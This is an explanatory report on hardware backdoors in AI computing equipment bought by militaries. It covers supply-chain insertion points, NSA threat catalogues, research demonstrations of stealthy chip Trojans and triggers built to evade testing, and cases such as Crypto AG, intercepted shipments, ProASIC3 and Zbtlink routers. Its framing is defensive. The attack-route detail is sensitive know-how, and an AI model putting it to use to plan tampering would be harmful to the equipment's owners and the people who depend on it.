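# Supply-chain trust in AI hardware: hidden backdoors in electronics and how military buyers decide which systems to trust

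## What a hardware backdoor is and why buyers worry about chips they did not make

A hardware backdoor is a hidden function in a chip, a circuit board or its built-in software that gives someone other than the owner access or control. Armed forces worry about backdoors because they run much of their work, including AI, on electronics that outside companies design, make, assemble and update. Any of those companies could add a backdoor, and so could a spy or hacker who infiltrated one of them.

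At least four companies contributed to an AI supercomputer that the US Navy's graduate university in Monterey, California, commissioned on 22 July 2026. The machine, a DGX GB300, has 36 general-purpose processors and 72 GPUs, the chips that do the heavy arithmetic of neural networks, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *NPS Launches First NVIDIA DGX GB300 AI Supercomputer in U.S. Military* (2026). The American company Nvidia designed both types of chip and donated the machine to the school's foundation. Vertiv, DDN and VAST Data contributed cooling, storage and data infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia donates a DGX GB300 to the US military's top science school*, cites an estimate of about $15 million for the single rack and says the school will use it for teaching and research, not live operations.

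Nvidia does not make its own chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* names TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea as makers of its silicon wafers, and SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as suppliers of its memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet are among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. These suppliers buy most of the raw materials. The report calls the supply chain "mainly concentrated in Asia". It does not trace the parts of any one rack, so the Monterey machine may have involved only some of these companies, or others as well.

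Some of this work is moving to the United States. TSMC had only just made some of its first GB300 GPUs in Arizona when the Navy's machine started up, and those chips still had to fly to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. James (2026), in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*, reported the same of Arizona-made chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia commits $1.5B to Amkor to expand US chip packaging*, reported that Nvidia is prepaying the packaging firm Amkor $1.5 billion for more capacity in Arizona. That would shorten the chips' journey but would not reduce the number of companies involved.

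The list can also grow after delivery, because the owner installs new versions of the machine's software for as long as it runs. Nvidia's update instructions for this type of rack cover ten separate software packages for parts such as the network cards, the switches that connect the GPUs, and the power supplies.

### From a design to a working server

A chip design starts as a description, written in a specialised programming language, of what the circuit should do. Software turns the description into a network of logic gates (small groups of transistors that each perform one elementary operation) and then into a layout, which fixes the shape and position of everything on the chip. Design teams rarely create a whole modern chip from scratch. They buy ready-made blocks of circuitry, called IP cores, from third parties and build them in, without always knowing what the blocks contain. When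 a factory supplies a block as a finished layout, its user may learn only the block's size and how to connect to it, according to *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), a US National Security Agency (NSA) guide to protecting military chips.

A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It prints each design onto a silicon wafer in layers. The same plant or another one then cuts the wafer into chips and packages them, mounting each chip on a base with electrical connections and, for a large GPU, placing memory beside it. After the packaged chips are tested, a contract manufacturer solders them onto boards and builds the boards into servers. An adversary could attack at any of these stages. The NSA's catalogue of threats to custom chips, published in August 2026, sorts them into 18 categories, according to the Intelligence Community News article *NSA releases guidance to address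 threats in ASIC development*.

Chips differ in how much of their circuitry is fixed at the factory. An application-specific integrated circuit, or ASIC, does one kind of work, such as encrypting a radio link, and nobody can change its circuitry after manufacture. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, leaves the factory as a grid of logic with no assigned function. The buyer loads a configuration file that sets which circuit the grid implements, and can load a different one later. Military equipment makers like FPGAs because a radar built in small numbers seldom justifies a custom chip. The foundry also doesn't see the part of the design contained in the configuration file.

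AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The usual example is a data-centre GPU. Its circuits are fixed, like an ASIC's, but it runs whatever program its owner loads. Its designer sells the same product to navies, banks and film studios, and a navy that buys one had no say in the design.

Firmware is low-level software, stored in a device, that starts and runs the device. It lies between hardware and ordinary software because its maker can change it after delivery, but the owner's operating system rarely examines it. A server contains many devices with their own firmware. An important one is the management controller, a small separate computer on the server board that lets administrators control the machine remotely, even when it is switched off. A large data centre would be hard to run without it, but an intruder who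 controlled it would have much of the same power as the administrators.

### Triggers, payloads and things that look like backdoors

A hardware backdoor can come from a hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, or from malicious firmware. Some writers use "backdoor" only for what the original designer put in and "Trojan" for what an outsider added later. The distinction matters little to a buyer, because the harm is the same whoever did it.

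A hidden function typically has a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. The trigger might be a date, a count of operations, or a particular number in the data. The NSA points out that an even simpler trigger is a change of surroundings, if the place where the device ends up working is distinctive enough. The device behaves normally until the condition occurs.

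A good trigger is hard to find by testing. Suppose a circuit waits for one particular 64-bit number. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities, and a tester who tried a billion every second would need about 585 years to try them all. The NSA uses the word "targetability" for how far an attack takes effect only in circumstances the adversary chooses. An attack with low targetability is more likely to turn up by accident or in standard tests. So the backdoors most useful to an enemy are generally the ones that ordinary testing is least likely to catch.

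Alarming behaviour in hardware is often accidental. The release notes for the DGX B300, a sister product of the Navy's machine, record that Nvidia fixed "unexpected system shutdowns" caused by a wrong temperature setting in the management controller's firmware. This was a mistake, but a similar flaw would suit a saboteur who wanted deniability, because the setting itself would not reveal why somebody chose it. An engineer who examines a chip can establish what a circuit does, but usually has to guess why somebody designed it that way. Buyers cannot ignore accidental flaws either, because an attacker who finds one first can use it.

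Counterfeit parts are a different problem from backdoors. Brookings' *Compromised By Design* describes the common kind: dealers salvage chips from discarded equipment, relabel them and sell them as new. The dealers want money rather than sabotage, and the danger is that a worn-out part fails early. Brookings says better detection and stricter screening have made progress against counterfeits, but the supply chain remained almost unprotected against chips compromised during design. Such a chip can be new and come from the right factory with the right papers, so screening for counterfeits would not catch it.

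Makers disclose some remote controls. The *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* states that the management controller's network connection "provides remote management" and tells administrators how to use it. Such a channel can technically do much of what a backdoor does, but the owner knows it exists and can restrict who uses it, put it on a separate network or watch the traffic. An undisclosed second password to the same controller would be a backdoor, even if the hardware were identical.

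### What a buyer is afraid of

The fears come down to three harms: leaked secrets, altered results, and a shutdown at a moment of the enemy's choosing.

Encryption protects a file in storage or in transit, but a processor ordinarily has to decrypt the file to work on it. A backdoor in the processor could therefore expose encryption keys, intelligence reports or the trained AI model itself. The attacker would still have to get the data out, which is very difficult, though not impossible, when the machine has no connection to the outside world.

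A payload that alters results needs no such exit. It could change a few numbers in a calculation so that a system overlooks one type of vehicle or accepts a forged signature. This harm is harder to notice in AI than in, say, payroll software, because a neural network's output is often an estimate that nobody can check against a known answer, and people expect it to be wrong now and then. An occasional error that helps an enemy would look much like an ordinary mistake.

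Shutdown is the crudest harm and perhaps the easiest to arrange, since the payload only has to stop something from working. The NSA gives the example of a component that distributes power through a system. It may be simple and handle nothing sensitive, but subverting it could still be catastrophic. Parts of a system often depend on one another in ways that designers notice only when they look closely. In a rack like the one in Monterey, where the power supplies run their own firmware, a buyer who inspected the GPUs but not the power supplies would have left a possible route to a shutdown unchecked.

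### Why hardware is harder to check than software

Attackers often use software backdoors too, but hardware backdoors are a special worry partly because every software check relies on the hardware it runs on. A program that scans memory for malicious code depends on the processor to fetch the memory's contents and compare them. If the processor returns false contents, the scan comes out clean. Reinstalling the operating system does not help, because the new copy runs on the same chip.

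Hardware backdoors are also harder to fix than software flaws, which a company can patch within days of discovering them. Sometimes a firmware update can switch off the affected function or work around it, and the owner of an FPGA can reload its configuration, but a malicious circuit in an ASIC or a GPU stays there until someone replaces the chip. Replacing the chips in a fleet of aircraft could take years, assuming that clean replacements exist.

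The buyer rarely sees the design, because chip designers guard their layouts as trade secrets. Even a buyer who obtained the files would have to check billions of transistors, then show that the foundry made exactly what the files describe.

Brookings argues from the history of cybersecurity that someone will exploit such openings, so buyers should plan how to stay secure once compromised hardware "inevitably" arrives. This inference from software to hardware is weaker than it sounds. An attacker who alters a chip has to commit long before the chip enters service, often without knowing which customer will receive it, and cannot correct a mistake afterwards. One discovered Trojan could ruin the foundry or design firm it came from. Using a stolen password is cheaper and less incriminating. These obstacles do not eliminate the danger, but they suggest that an adversary would save such an attack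 for a target worth the trouble.

### Trust, assurance and the buyer's question

A buyer can deal with the problem by choosing a supplier it trusts, accepting a part because of who made it, where, and with what kind of staff. Assurance is based instead on evidence about the part itself, such as a design review, test results, or a record of everyone who handled the chip.

Official definitions of hardware assurance have moved towards requiring evidence. A 2018 presentation at a National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) conference gave the Pentagon's definition as the level of confidence that microelectronics work as intended and are free of known vulnerabilities, whether inserted "intentionally or unintentionally". The NSA's 2022 definition requires an "evidence-supported level of confidence", so a supplier's reputation alone would not satisfy it. It focuses on adversaries, and says the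 device should show no unexpected behaviour caused by an adversary and have no known weakness that would let one influence the system.

Trust in a maker and evidence about its chip overlap in practice. Much of the evidence comes from the maker, so a buyer who relies on its test reports is still trusting the maker. Even an honest company may have a dishonest employee or an intruder in its network, and sometimes no vetted supplier makes what the buyer needs. Rambus, which sells security designs to chip makers and so has an interest in the matter, welcomed the NSA's August 2026 guidance because it leaves the Pentagon's requirements for trusted suppliers in place and adds a method for cases those requirements cannot cover.

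No amount of evidence brings the risk to zero, and every further test takes money and time, so buyers have to decide how much evidence is enough for each task. The Monterey rack will help officers model the weather and plan for disasters. If a hidden function spoiled a student's forecast, the school would lose some work. In the same month, Constantin (2026) reported in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* that a commercial AI cloud would move into secure data centres for American intelligence and defence agencies. The same fault there could get people killed, and a far more capable adversary would have reason to plant it.

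The NSA assigns one of three levels of protection according to the harm that failure or subversion would cause. It developed these levels for custom chips. In 2022, the agency also listed guides for off-the-shelf parts among those "available and anticipated", but its public list of these reports, *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, still included none after the additions of August 2026. Its best-practice guides cover ASICs and FPGAs. A military buyer of ready-made GPUs can therefore use the levels to judge how much is at stake, but has no comparable guide on what evidence to ask for.

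## Where a backdoor can enter between design and delivery

An adversary can add a backdoor to a chip through its written requirements, its design files, the factory, the delivery route or a later software update. Different people have access at each stage, and they differ in how much they know about who will use the chip.

The NSA sorts these routes into two catalogues, one for FPGAs and one for ASICs. The NSA last updated its FPGA catalogue in May 2024 and published the ASIC catalogue on 25 August 2026. As Roza (2022), in *NSA DoD Microelectronics*, explains, the FPGA catalogue does not try to list every technique an attacker might use. It groups attacks that call for similar defences, and there are ten groups:

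| What the adversary does | Where |
|---|---|
| Uses a known weakness in the FPGA or its design software | Any stage |
| Inserts a malicious counterfeit | Factory, transit or storage |
| Compromises the buyer's own design work | Design |
| Compromises assembly, or the loading of keys and settings | Board assembly |
| Compromises a third-party design block | Design |
| Swaps the configuration file on the device | Assembly or later |
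| Substitutes altered design software | Design |
| Alters the design of the FPGA family itself | FPGA maker |
| Compromises a ready-made single-board computer | Board assembly |
| Alters design software while its vendor is developing it | Software vendor |

The NSA's announcement of the ASIC catalogue, which Intelligence Community News reprinted, names four of the catalogue's 18 categories: design requirements, IT systems, design software and third-party design blocks. Rambus lists 17 points of possible compromise from the guide that accompanies the catalogue, starting with the requirements and ending with the user documentation. The ASIC catalogue probably has more entries because an ASIC's buyer commissions the whole circuit, not just a configuration file.

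### Requirements and design blocks

The earliest way to insert a backdoor is to alter the document that states what the chip must do. Akaoma's *CAPEC-671 Requirements for ASIC Functionality Maliciously Altered* reproduces an entry on this attack from a public catalogue kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. The attacker needs access to the system in which a chip maker or foundry stores its customers' requirements. The entry rates the attack as unlikely but severe. The attacker can easily target one customer, since each set of requirements belongs to one customer's chip.

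A forged requirement could also be hard to catch, because engineers test a chip against its requirements and the chip would pass. In its guide for the most critical FPGA systems, the NSA tells programmes to reject any function that no requirement explains, but the forged requirement would explain the backdoor. The customer would have to notice that the chip maker's copy of the requirements no longer matched its own.

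A backdoor can enter a chip through a third-party design block. An employee of the block's vendor, or an intruder in the vendor's network, could hide a function in the block before anyone buys it. Many companies may use the same block in their chips, so an attacker with a single target needs a trigger specific to that target. Oberg (2024) writes in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security* that vendors often supply their blocks without any security evidence. Oberg co-founded a company that sells tools for producing such evidence.

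A buyer has the best chance of noticing a hidden function in a bought-in design block when the block arrives as readable source code. The NSA tells programmes to refuse code that a vendor has deliberately scrambled, and to examine the rest for malicious functions. PQShield, which sells encryption blocks, reports in *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* that the NSA now wants buyers to treat bought-in encryption blocks for ASICs as untrusted until they have been independently verified.

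### Design code, design software and layout

The chip's own designers have better access than any block vendor. The NSA describes an insider who rewrites part of the design, changes its settings, or substitutes a configuration file made with the team's own tools and keys. The insider could also weaken the tests so that they no longer exercise the malicious part. An outsider who broke into the design network could do much the same. Designers usually know what the chip is for, so they can tailor a backdoor to that use. Colleagues are the most likely to notice, provided the rules require someone other than the author to review each change.

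In 2008 King, Tucek and colleagues, in *Designing and implementing malicious hardware*, showed how much an attacker could gain from a small change at this stage. They altered the design of the open-source LEON processor and ran Linux on it. They added 1,341 logic gates to a design of about 1.8 million, an increase of less than 0.1%. The extra circuitry let an attacker load hidden firmware and then log in with full control of the machine. The Information Trust Institute's *Research Team Develops Malicious Hardware* quotes King as calling it "the ultimate back door", because the attack used no software bugs. It therefore defeated checks for faulty or malicious software, because the change was in the processor and the operating system was working correctly.

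In 2010 Hicks and colleagues responded with a tool that searches a design for circuitry that doesn't affect test results, and it flagged the Illinois team's additions. A year later Sturton and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that tool, built malicious circuits that it missed. Neither paper refuted King's main point that a few hundred or a few thousand gates are enough to take over a computer. A reviewer who knows one hiding method may also not recognise the next.

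The software that engineers use to design chips is another way in. Intel's *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits* (2020) lists design tools and third-party plug-ins among the threats, alongside insiders. Because these tools produce the gates and the layout, an altered one could add circuitry that no engineer wrote. It would have to find a suitable place by itself in a design the attacker had never seen, which is difficult but possible. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, cites a demonstration in which standard commercial tools inserted Trojans automatically.

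The NSA distinguishes between a design tool swapped at the customer's site and one altered at the vendor's. A swap affects one customer, who can catch it by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint with the one the vendor signed. If an adversary changed the software while the vendor was still writing it, every customer gets the altered version and the fingerprints match. The customer then has to show that the finished configuration file does exactly what the source code describes. The NSA recommends this check but says it is technically difficult for FPGAs.

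Many companies send a chip's source code, or its network of gates, to an outside design house, which produces the layout by placing every component and routing every wire. Most design houses also add test circuitry that gives access to the chip's internal signals. Chip makers often encrypt or destroy this test connection after testing, because anyone who could still use it might read secrets out of the chip. A dishonest employee at the design house could leave the connection usable or add a Trojan to the design.

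Sisejkovic and colleagues consider how well an attacker must understand a design to do real harm. An attacker can insert a Trojan that flips a signal at random without understanding the design, but it may never activate, or may activate during testing. To stop a radar's processor on command, an attacker has to know that the chip is a processor and will go into a radar, which instructions it uses and where it decodes them. A design house that receives the source code can read most of this directly, while a foundry would have to work it out from the layout. The customer might notice a change by comparing the returned layout with the gates it sent, but only if it kept the skill and software to do so.

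### Masks, wafers and packages

The foundry, or sometimes a separate mask maker, turns the complete layout into masks, the patterned plates through which the foundry prints each layer onto the wafer. The NSA lists the steps that an adversary could compromise inside an authorised factory: the transfer of the layout file, the making and storage of the masks, wafer manufacturing, wafer testing, cutting and packaging, package testing, and the loading of data unique to each chip. It calls the resulting chips "malicious counterfeits", although they come from the authorised factory. Most factories that make FPGAs are foreign-owned. The NSA says its experts can think of feasible attacks on every fabrication safeguard they have considered.

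According to the National Academies' *The Growing Threat to Air Force Mission-Critical Electronics* (2019), "a handful of rogue transistors" could in principle cause a device containing several chips to fail. In two academic demonstrations, researchers went further and tried to leave almost nothing for an inspector to find.

Becker and colleagues (2013) showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that a backdoor can be built into a chip without adding transistors or wires. Foundries mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. Changing the dopants in a few existing transistors can permanently set their output to one value. The researchers did this to a random number generator modelled on one from Intel, and cut the unpredictability of its output from 128 bits to 32. That leaves about 4.3 billion possibilities, few enough for an ordinary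 computer to try them all, so an attacker could guess encryption keys made from the numbers. The altered design still passed its built-in self-test and standard tests of randomness. It would also have passed an optical inspection that compared its wiring with a clean copy's, because the wiring was unchanged. Sugawara and colleagues showed in 2014 that an electron microscope can reveal such changes, but the examiner must first strip the chip down to the right layer.

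*A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (Yang et al., 2016) describes a malicious circuit that can be as small as a single gate. The circuit collects a little charge each time a nearby wire switches. Ordinary programs switch that wire too rarely for the charge to build up, but the attacker's program switches it rapidly until the circuit activates and gives the program full privileges. Most tests look for digital triggers, such as a particular number in the data, whereas this trigger is accumulated charge. Yang and colleagues had a chip made with the circuit in it, and a varied set of ordinary programs never activated it. In 2018, Hou and colleagues proposed a defence that monitors important wires for abnormally frequent switching. Designers must choose the right wires and build the defence in before manufacture, so it cannot protect chips already in service.

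Both demonstrations apply to an attacker who can alter a chip's layout after the customer has finished checking it. They do not show that a foundry employee could make such a change unnoticed in a working factory, where hundreds of people handle a production run and a change to one mask affects every wafer printed with it. How precisely an attacker can choose a target depends on the product, because a foundry may know which defence contractor ordered an ASIC, but not what the buyer of an FPGA will use it for.

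To check whether a foundry altered a chip, the customer can have a laboratory take a sample apart and compare it with the original layout. The NSA points out that this comparison fails if the adversary altered the design at the FPGA maker, because the layout then contains the malicious function too and no clean version exists.

A backdoor can be added during packaging without changing the silicon. A packaging plant could stack a second chip inside the package to listen in, add a kill switch, or change the connections between the chip and its pins to disable a security feature. Sisejkovic and colleagues add that a hidden antenna could receive the trigger signal. Many FPGAs carry a secret key that can prove their identity, but checking it would not reveal this tampering, because the chip inside is genuine. The NSA relies on visual inspection and three-dimensional X-rays to find the extra part.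 Its new ASIC guidance deals mainly with single-chip packages, according to Rambus, so it largely leaves out the type of package used for a large GPU with memory beside it.

### Boards, firmware, shipping and updates

Chips are hard to redesign by the time a contract manufacturer assembles them onto a board, but a worker could still replace one with an altered chip or add a component. The paperwork for a large server order may name the customer, so an attacker at this stage can target a particular buyer more easily than most foundry workers could. The NSA pays as much attention to the loading of keys and configuration files, which often happens during assembly, as to these physical changes. Someone who copied the keys could later produce files that the device would accept as genuine. An owner could find an added component by comparing the board with its drawings, but might not notice copied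 keys, because copying leaves the board unchanged.

Inserting a backdoor through firmware takes even less physical work. An adversary who swaps an FPGA's configuration file replaces the circuit without needing access to a foundry. The NSA's defence is for the chip to check a cryptographic signature every time it loads the file. Other devices on a board also have firmware, and whoever loads it at the factory could install an altered version. The ASIC guidance excludes firmware and software that run on the chip, so a programme following it would need another source of rules for firmware.

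An attacker who intercepts a shipment can see where it is going, which few people earlier in the supply chain know, and can tamper with only the machine bound for a particular base. TAME, a forum on trusted microelectronics, notes reports of attackers intercepting routers and flash drives on the way to their buyers. The NSA recommends carriers approved for secret shipments, hardened containers and numbered seals, with the numbers written on every copy of the shipping papers. A broken seal would alert the recipient, though a skilled attacker might replace it. Chips can also be tampered with in storage, so the NSA's guide recommends keeping a chip's designers out of the room where the finished chips are kept.

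A backdoor can also enter through any update the owner installs. The vendor's firmware developers, anyone who can use the vendor's signing keys, and the owner's administrators all have access at this stage. They could change much of what the device does, and they can see which customers have bought it before deciding whether to attack, rather than committing years in advance. A signature proves only that the vendor, or someone with its key, approved the file. If the vendor is dishonest, or an intruder altered the code before signing, the device will install the backdoor like any other update. The owner's best hope is that another customer or an outside researcher examines the same update, which is less likely if the vendor sends it to only one customer.

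### The foundry compared with cheaper routes

Many engineers regard the foundry as the weakest point. Sisejkovic and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through a simple scoring system. They divide the difficulty of understanding the design, from 1 for source code to 5 for a finished device, by 2 if the attacker works somewhere the customer cannot supervise. This gives the effort:

effort = difficulty of understanding ÷ environment

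The environment counts as 1 if the customer trusts it and 2 if not. For impact, they multiply the same number by 2 if the attacker can change the design directly and by 1 if not:

impact = environment × access

| Attack, as scored by Sisejkovic and colleagues | Effort | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Infected source-code block used in the customer's own office | 1 | 1 |
| Dishonest employee of the customer alters source code | 1 | 2 |
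| Outside design house alters source code | 0.5 | 4 |
| Foundry alters the layout | 1.5 | 4 |
| Foundry changes dopants | 2 | 4 |
| Assembly plant alters the package | 2 | 2 |
| Reseller swaps the finished device | 2.5 | 2 |

By these scores, the outside design house is the most attractive place for an attack, ahead of the foundry, and the paper ranks the two together as the greatest threats. But the scores follow almost entirely from the paper's assumptions. Anyone who can change the design directly at an unsupervised site gets the maximum impact score, even without a useful target. The scores also leave out the cost of getting in, the risk of discovery, firmware and later updates. A design block scores low because its vendor cannot edit the rest of the chip, but if the designers connect the block to the chip's memory, it may be able to read everything there while the chip is running. The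 low score for a swapped device is also hard to accept, because the reseller does not need to understand the original chip if somebody else has already prepared the substitute.

The NSA evidently regards design blocks, assembly and configuration files as within reach of a wider range of adversaries than the foundry. Jamison (2026) explains in *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* that the agency considers how much access, technology and money an attack requires, as well as its effect and how reliably the adversary can aim it. Its three levels of assurance, LoA1 to LoA3, add progressively more demanding attacks. At LoA1, the NSA already expects FPGA programmes to guard against infected design blocks, tampering during assembly and swapped configuration files. It adds malicious changes inside an authorised factory and changes to the design of the FPGA family only at LoA2.

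Much of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who the attacker is. Sisejkovic and colleagues assume that the foundry is already hostile and ask how hard it would be for it to insert a backdoor. The NSA also counts the difficulty of getting inside the foundry. A government that can give orders to a foundry on its own territory already has that access, and could reach every chip the foundry makes for a foreign military. A government without such a foundry would have to recruit or place someone in one, and would usually do better to bribe a block vendor, steal a signing key or tamper with a shipment.

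However, an owner who discovers altered firmware, configuration files or boards can usually fix them without replacing every chip. For most adversaries, then, attacking through the foundry seems to be an expensive option to save for a rare and valuable target. A buyer with a limited budget should generally secure its design blocks, firmware and deliveries first, unless it depends on a foundry that a likely enemy controls or could later control.

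Attackers at different stages can also work together. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) places the risk of Trojans mainly in early design and manufacturing, but warns that such collusion can do more damage. In an example from Sisejkovic and colleagues, an employee of the chip's owner reveals that a processor will control an aircraft. The design house then adds a circuit that stops the processor when it receives a radio signal, the packaging plant adds the antenna, and a worker at the aircraft maker installs the chip in the chosen plane. The researchers think such cooperation may be more likely than a lone attacker, since each person has only one fairly simple task. For its highest level, the NSA likewise assumes that one or more people with security clearances are working for the enemy. But each extra accomplice has to be recruited and could expose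 the others.

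## What documented cases show

In three well-documented operations, spy agencies secretly altered equipment before it reached foreign buyers. None of them used a Trojan inserted at a foundry, and nobody has publicly confirmed such a Trojan in a military system in service. The rest of the record consists of hidden functions whose purpose is uncertain, counterfeits sold for profit, and allegations that outsiders have been unable to check.

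| Evidence | Case | Route | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed operation | Crypto AG cipher machines, 1970–2018 | Secret ownership of the maker | Full list of weakened models and their buyers |
| Confirmed operation | NSA tampering with network equipment, published 2014 | Shipping | Number of devices and most of the targets |
| Confirmed operation | Exploding pagers and radios in Lebanon, 2024 | Front companies | Some details of manufacture and sale |
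| Hidden access confirmed, malice not shown | ProASIC3 chip, 2012 | Maker's own design | Whether anyone misused it |
| Hidden access confirmed, malice not shown | Zbtlink routers, 2026 | Maker's firmware | Whether anyone used it to spy |
| Counterfeits confirmed, sabotage not shown | Parts in US military equipment, 2012 | Parts dealers | Whether any held a hidden function |
| Reported without public technical proof | Chinese-made power inverters, 2025 | Apparently the equipment makers | Which products, and what the devices were for |
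| Disputed | Supermicro servers, 2018 and 2021 | Board assembly, firmware and updates | Whether the attacks happened |

### Three confirmed operations

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. Their reports relied on the agencies' internal histories. The NSA helped shape the encryption so that the output looked random but American and German codebreakers could read it. Germany sold its share in the 1990s, and the CIA kept its stake until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry confirmed the CIA's role in November 2020.

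Some people had been suspicious for decades. In 1977 the company dismissed an engineer after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syria's diplomatic messages. He had apparently fixed the Syrians' machines without telling his employer. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, but sales continued. Comparing a machine with its blueprints would not have revealed the weakness to a customer, because it was part of the design.

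The NSA also tampered with other companies' products in transit to buyers. In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an article describing the practice from a June 2010 internal NSA newsletter. Staff diverted shipments of servers and routers to a secret location, opened the boxes, installed implants that would later contact the agency, and sent the boxes on. A photograph shows them opening a carton marked Cisco. The NSA manager who wrote the article ranked these operations among his unit's most productive and mentioned an implant that first made contact after several months. Cisco's chief executive protested to President Obama.

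Citing other leaked documents, The New York Times reported in September 2013 that the NSA had found ways into some commercial encryption chips, either by working with their makers or by exploiting flaws. Someone familiar with another case told the newspaper that an American manufacturer had agreed to add a backdoor to hardware that a foreign intelligence target had ordered. The newspaper named neither the chips nor the manufacturer, so outsiders can't tell which chips had deliberate backdoors and which had ordinary mistakes.

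On 17 September 2024, explosives inside thousands of pagers in Lebanon detonated almost simultaneously. The armed group Hezbollah had given the pagers to its members. Hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed at least 37 people, including children, and injured about 3,000. In November 2024, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, acknowledged that he had approved the pager attack.

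Israeli intelligence had sold the pagers through front companies, under the brand of a Taiwanese firm that denied making them. Reuters reported that each battery pack hid a thin sheet of plastic explosive and had no ordinary metal detonator. The pagers worked normally until a message set them off. Reuters also reported that Hezbollah had passed some of them through airport-style scanners and found nothing. Former Israeli agents told CBS that Hezbollah had started buying the radios about ten years earlier. The case shows that a state will run a fake supplier for years to reach one customer, and that a buyer who suspects sabotage can inspect the goods and still miss it, although the attack did not involve a hidden circuit in a chip.

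### The ProASIC3 chip

The American company Actel, which Microsemi later acquired, designed and sold the ProASIC3, an FPGA for military and industrial use. The maker advertised that nobody could read a customer's configuration back out of the chip. Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, reported that the chip contained a way to read it, which a secret key unlocked.

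The researchers started with the chip's test port, a standard connection that factories use to check chips. The maker had not published the port's commands, so they worked out some of them from files that its design software generated. They then tried every other command and measured how the chip's power use changed in response. One of the hidden functions they found required a 128-bit key and had strong protection against this kind of measurement. They estimated that extracting the key with ordinary equipment would take about 2,000 years, but with a more sensitive sensor they did it in about a day. With the key they could read the configuration, rewrite memory that had seemed permanent, and recover a configuration that the chip's owner had erased. That last ability would matter to an army that relies on erasing its equipment before capture. They found the same function in several of the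 company's other chip families.

Microsemi replied on 31 May 2012, after a draft of the paper had leaked. It said the chip had "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security", according to Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012). The company described the function as an internal test facility, disabled in every chip it shipped, and said it could not check the researchers' results without their equipment. New Electronics' *Microsemi reacts to ProASIC3 FPGA backdoor claim* reports that Microsemi also said anyone using the test mode would need the customer's passcode. The researchers answered that this protection worked only if the customer set a particular fuse, and that the company did not tell customers about it.

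Who put the function there is largely settled. Blogs blamed Chinese factories, but the paper never did. Skorobogatov writes in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi later reviewed the findings with him and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. The paper also reports traces of the function in the company's own software, which suggest that the designers included it on purpose. This does not show that they meant to spy on anyone, since makers need some way to test chips that customers return as faulty.

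For the owner, though, a test interface with an undisclosed key works as a backdoor. An attacker would ordinarily need access to the chip's test port. Skorobogatov and Woods warned of remote attacks on systems that connect this port to a network, but reported no such attack. They also had a commercial interest, because Woods's company owned the patented scanning method. Sahu (2024), in *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors*, found little information about any real use of the backdoor after the original paper.

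### Routers with hidden remote control

The clearest new case from 2026 involves firmware in routers from the Chinese brand Zbtlink. VulnCheck, an American cybersecurity company, bought one of the routers and found a program that contacted an outside server and carried out any command it received, with full control of the router. Baines reports in *ENDLESSDOORS Is Phoning Home. Pick Up* that the same program was in every firmware file on the maker's download page, covering 20 models. It ran under a name that made it look like a routine part of the operating system. It did not check who sent its commands, so anyone who could intercept the connection could take over the router, as VulnCheck did in its own laboratory.

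Zbtlink suspended sales of the affected models and withdrew the firmware, according to Dunya News' *Chinese router maker suspends sales after researchers uncover security backdoor* (2026). The company called the program a support tool for use with the customer's explicit permission, and said nobody had ever misused it. VulnCheck found no way for a customer to give or refuse permission. Because strangers could take over the channel, Zbtlink could not know whether anyone had misused it.

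VulnCheck then bought an $88 router from a small New York company that had put its own label on a Zbtlink product. The router's 2019 firmware contained two other hidden programs. One could copy the owner's internet login and redirect the router's traffic. Nobody owned that program's backup web address any more, so VulnCheck registered it. By 21 August 2026, 392 devices had contacted the address, all but two of them in China and most on the network of the phone company China Mobile. Baines calls this "domestic Chinese surveillance technology" in *Chinese Implants in the Supply Chain*.

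The programs' abilities are well documented, but the evidence does not fully support that label. A phone company that managed its customers' routers remotely might produce much the same pattern of contacts, and VulnCheck, which sells threat detection, published no example of anyone spying through the routers. The relabelling is a more certain problem for buyers, because someone who avoided the Zbtlink name could have bought the same hardware and firmware under another one. A Canadian reseller wrote its own firmware for Zbtlink hardware, and the version VulnCheck examined contained none of the three programs.

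### Counterfeits in American weapons

The largest count in the public record is of counterfeit parts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) found 1,800 cases of suspect counterfeit electronics in the Pentagon's supply chain, involving more than a million parts. Suspect parts had reached the US Air Force's largest cargo plane, a Navy surveillance plane and assemblies meant for special operations helicopters. The cases came from 2009 and 2010, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012). Investigators followed 100 of the cases back through the supply chain and traced about 70% of the suspect parts in them to China.

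These figures measure the trade in counterfeit parts, though they are sometimes cited as measures of sabotage. The committee's count shows that large numbers of parts with false origins could pass through military purchasing, and a saboteur could have used the same dealers.

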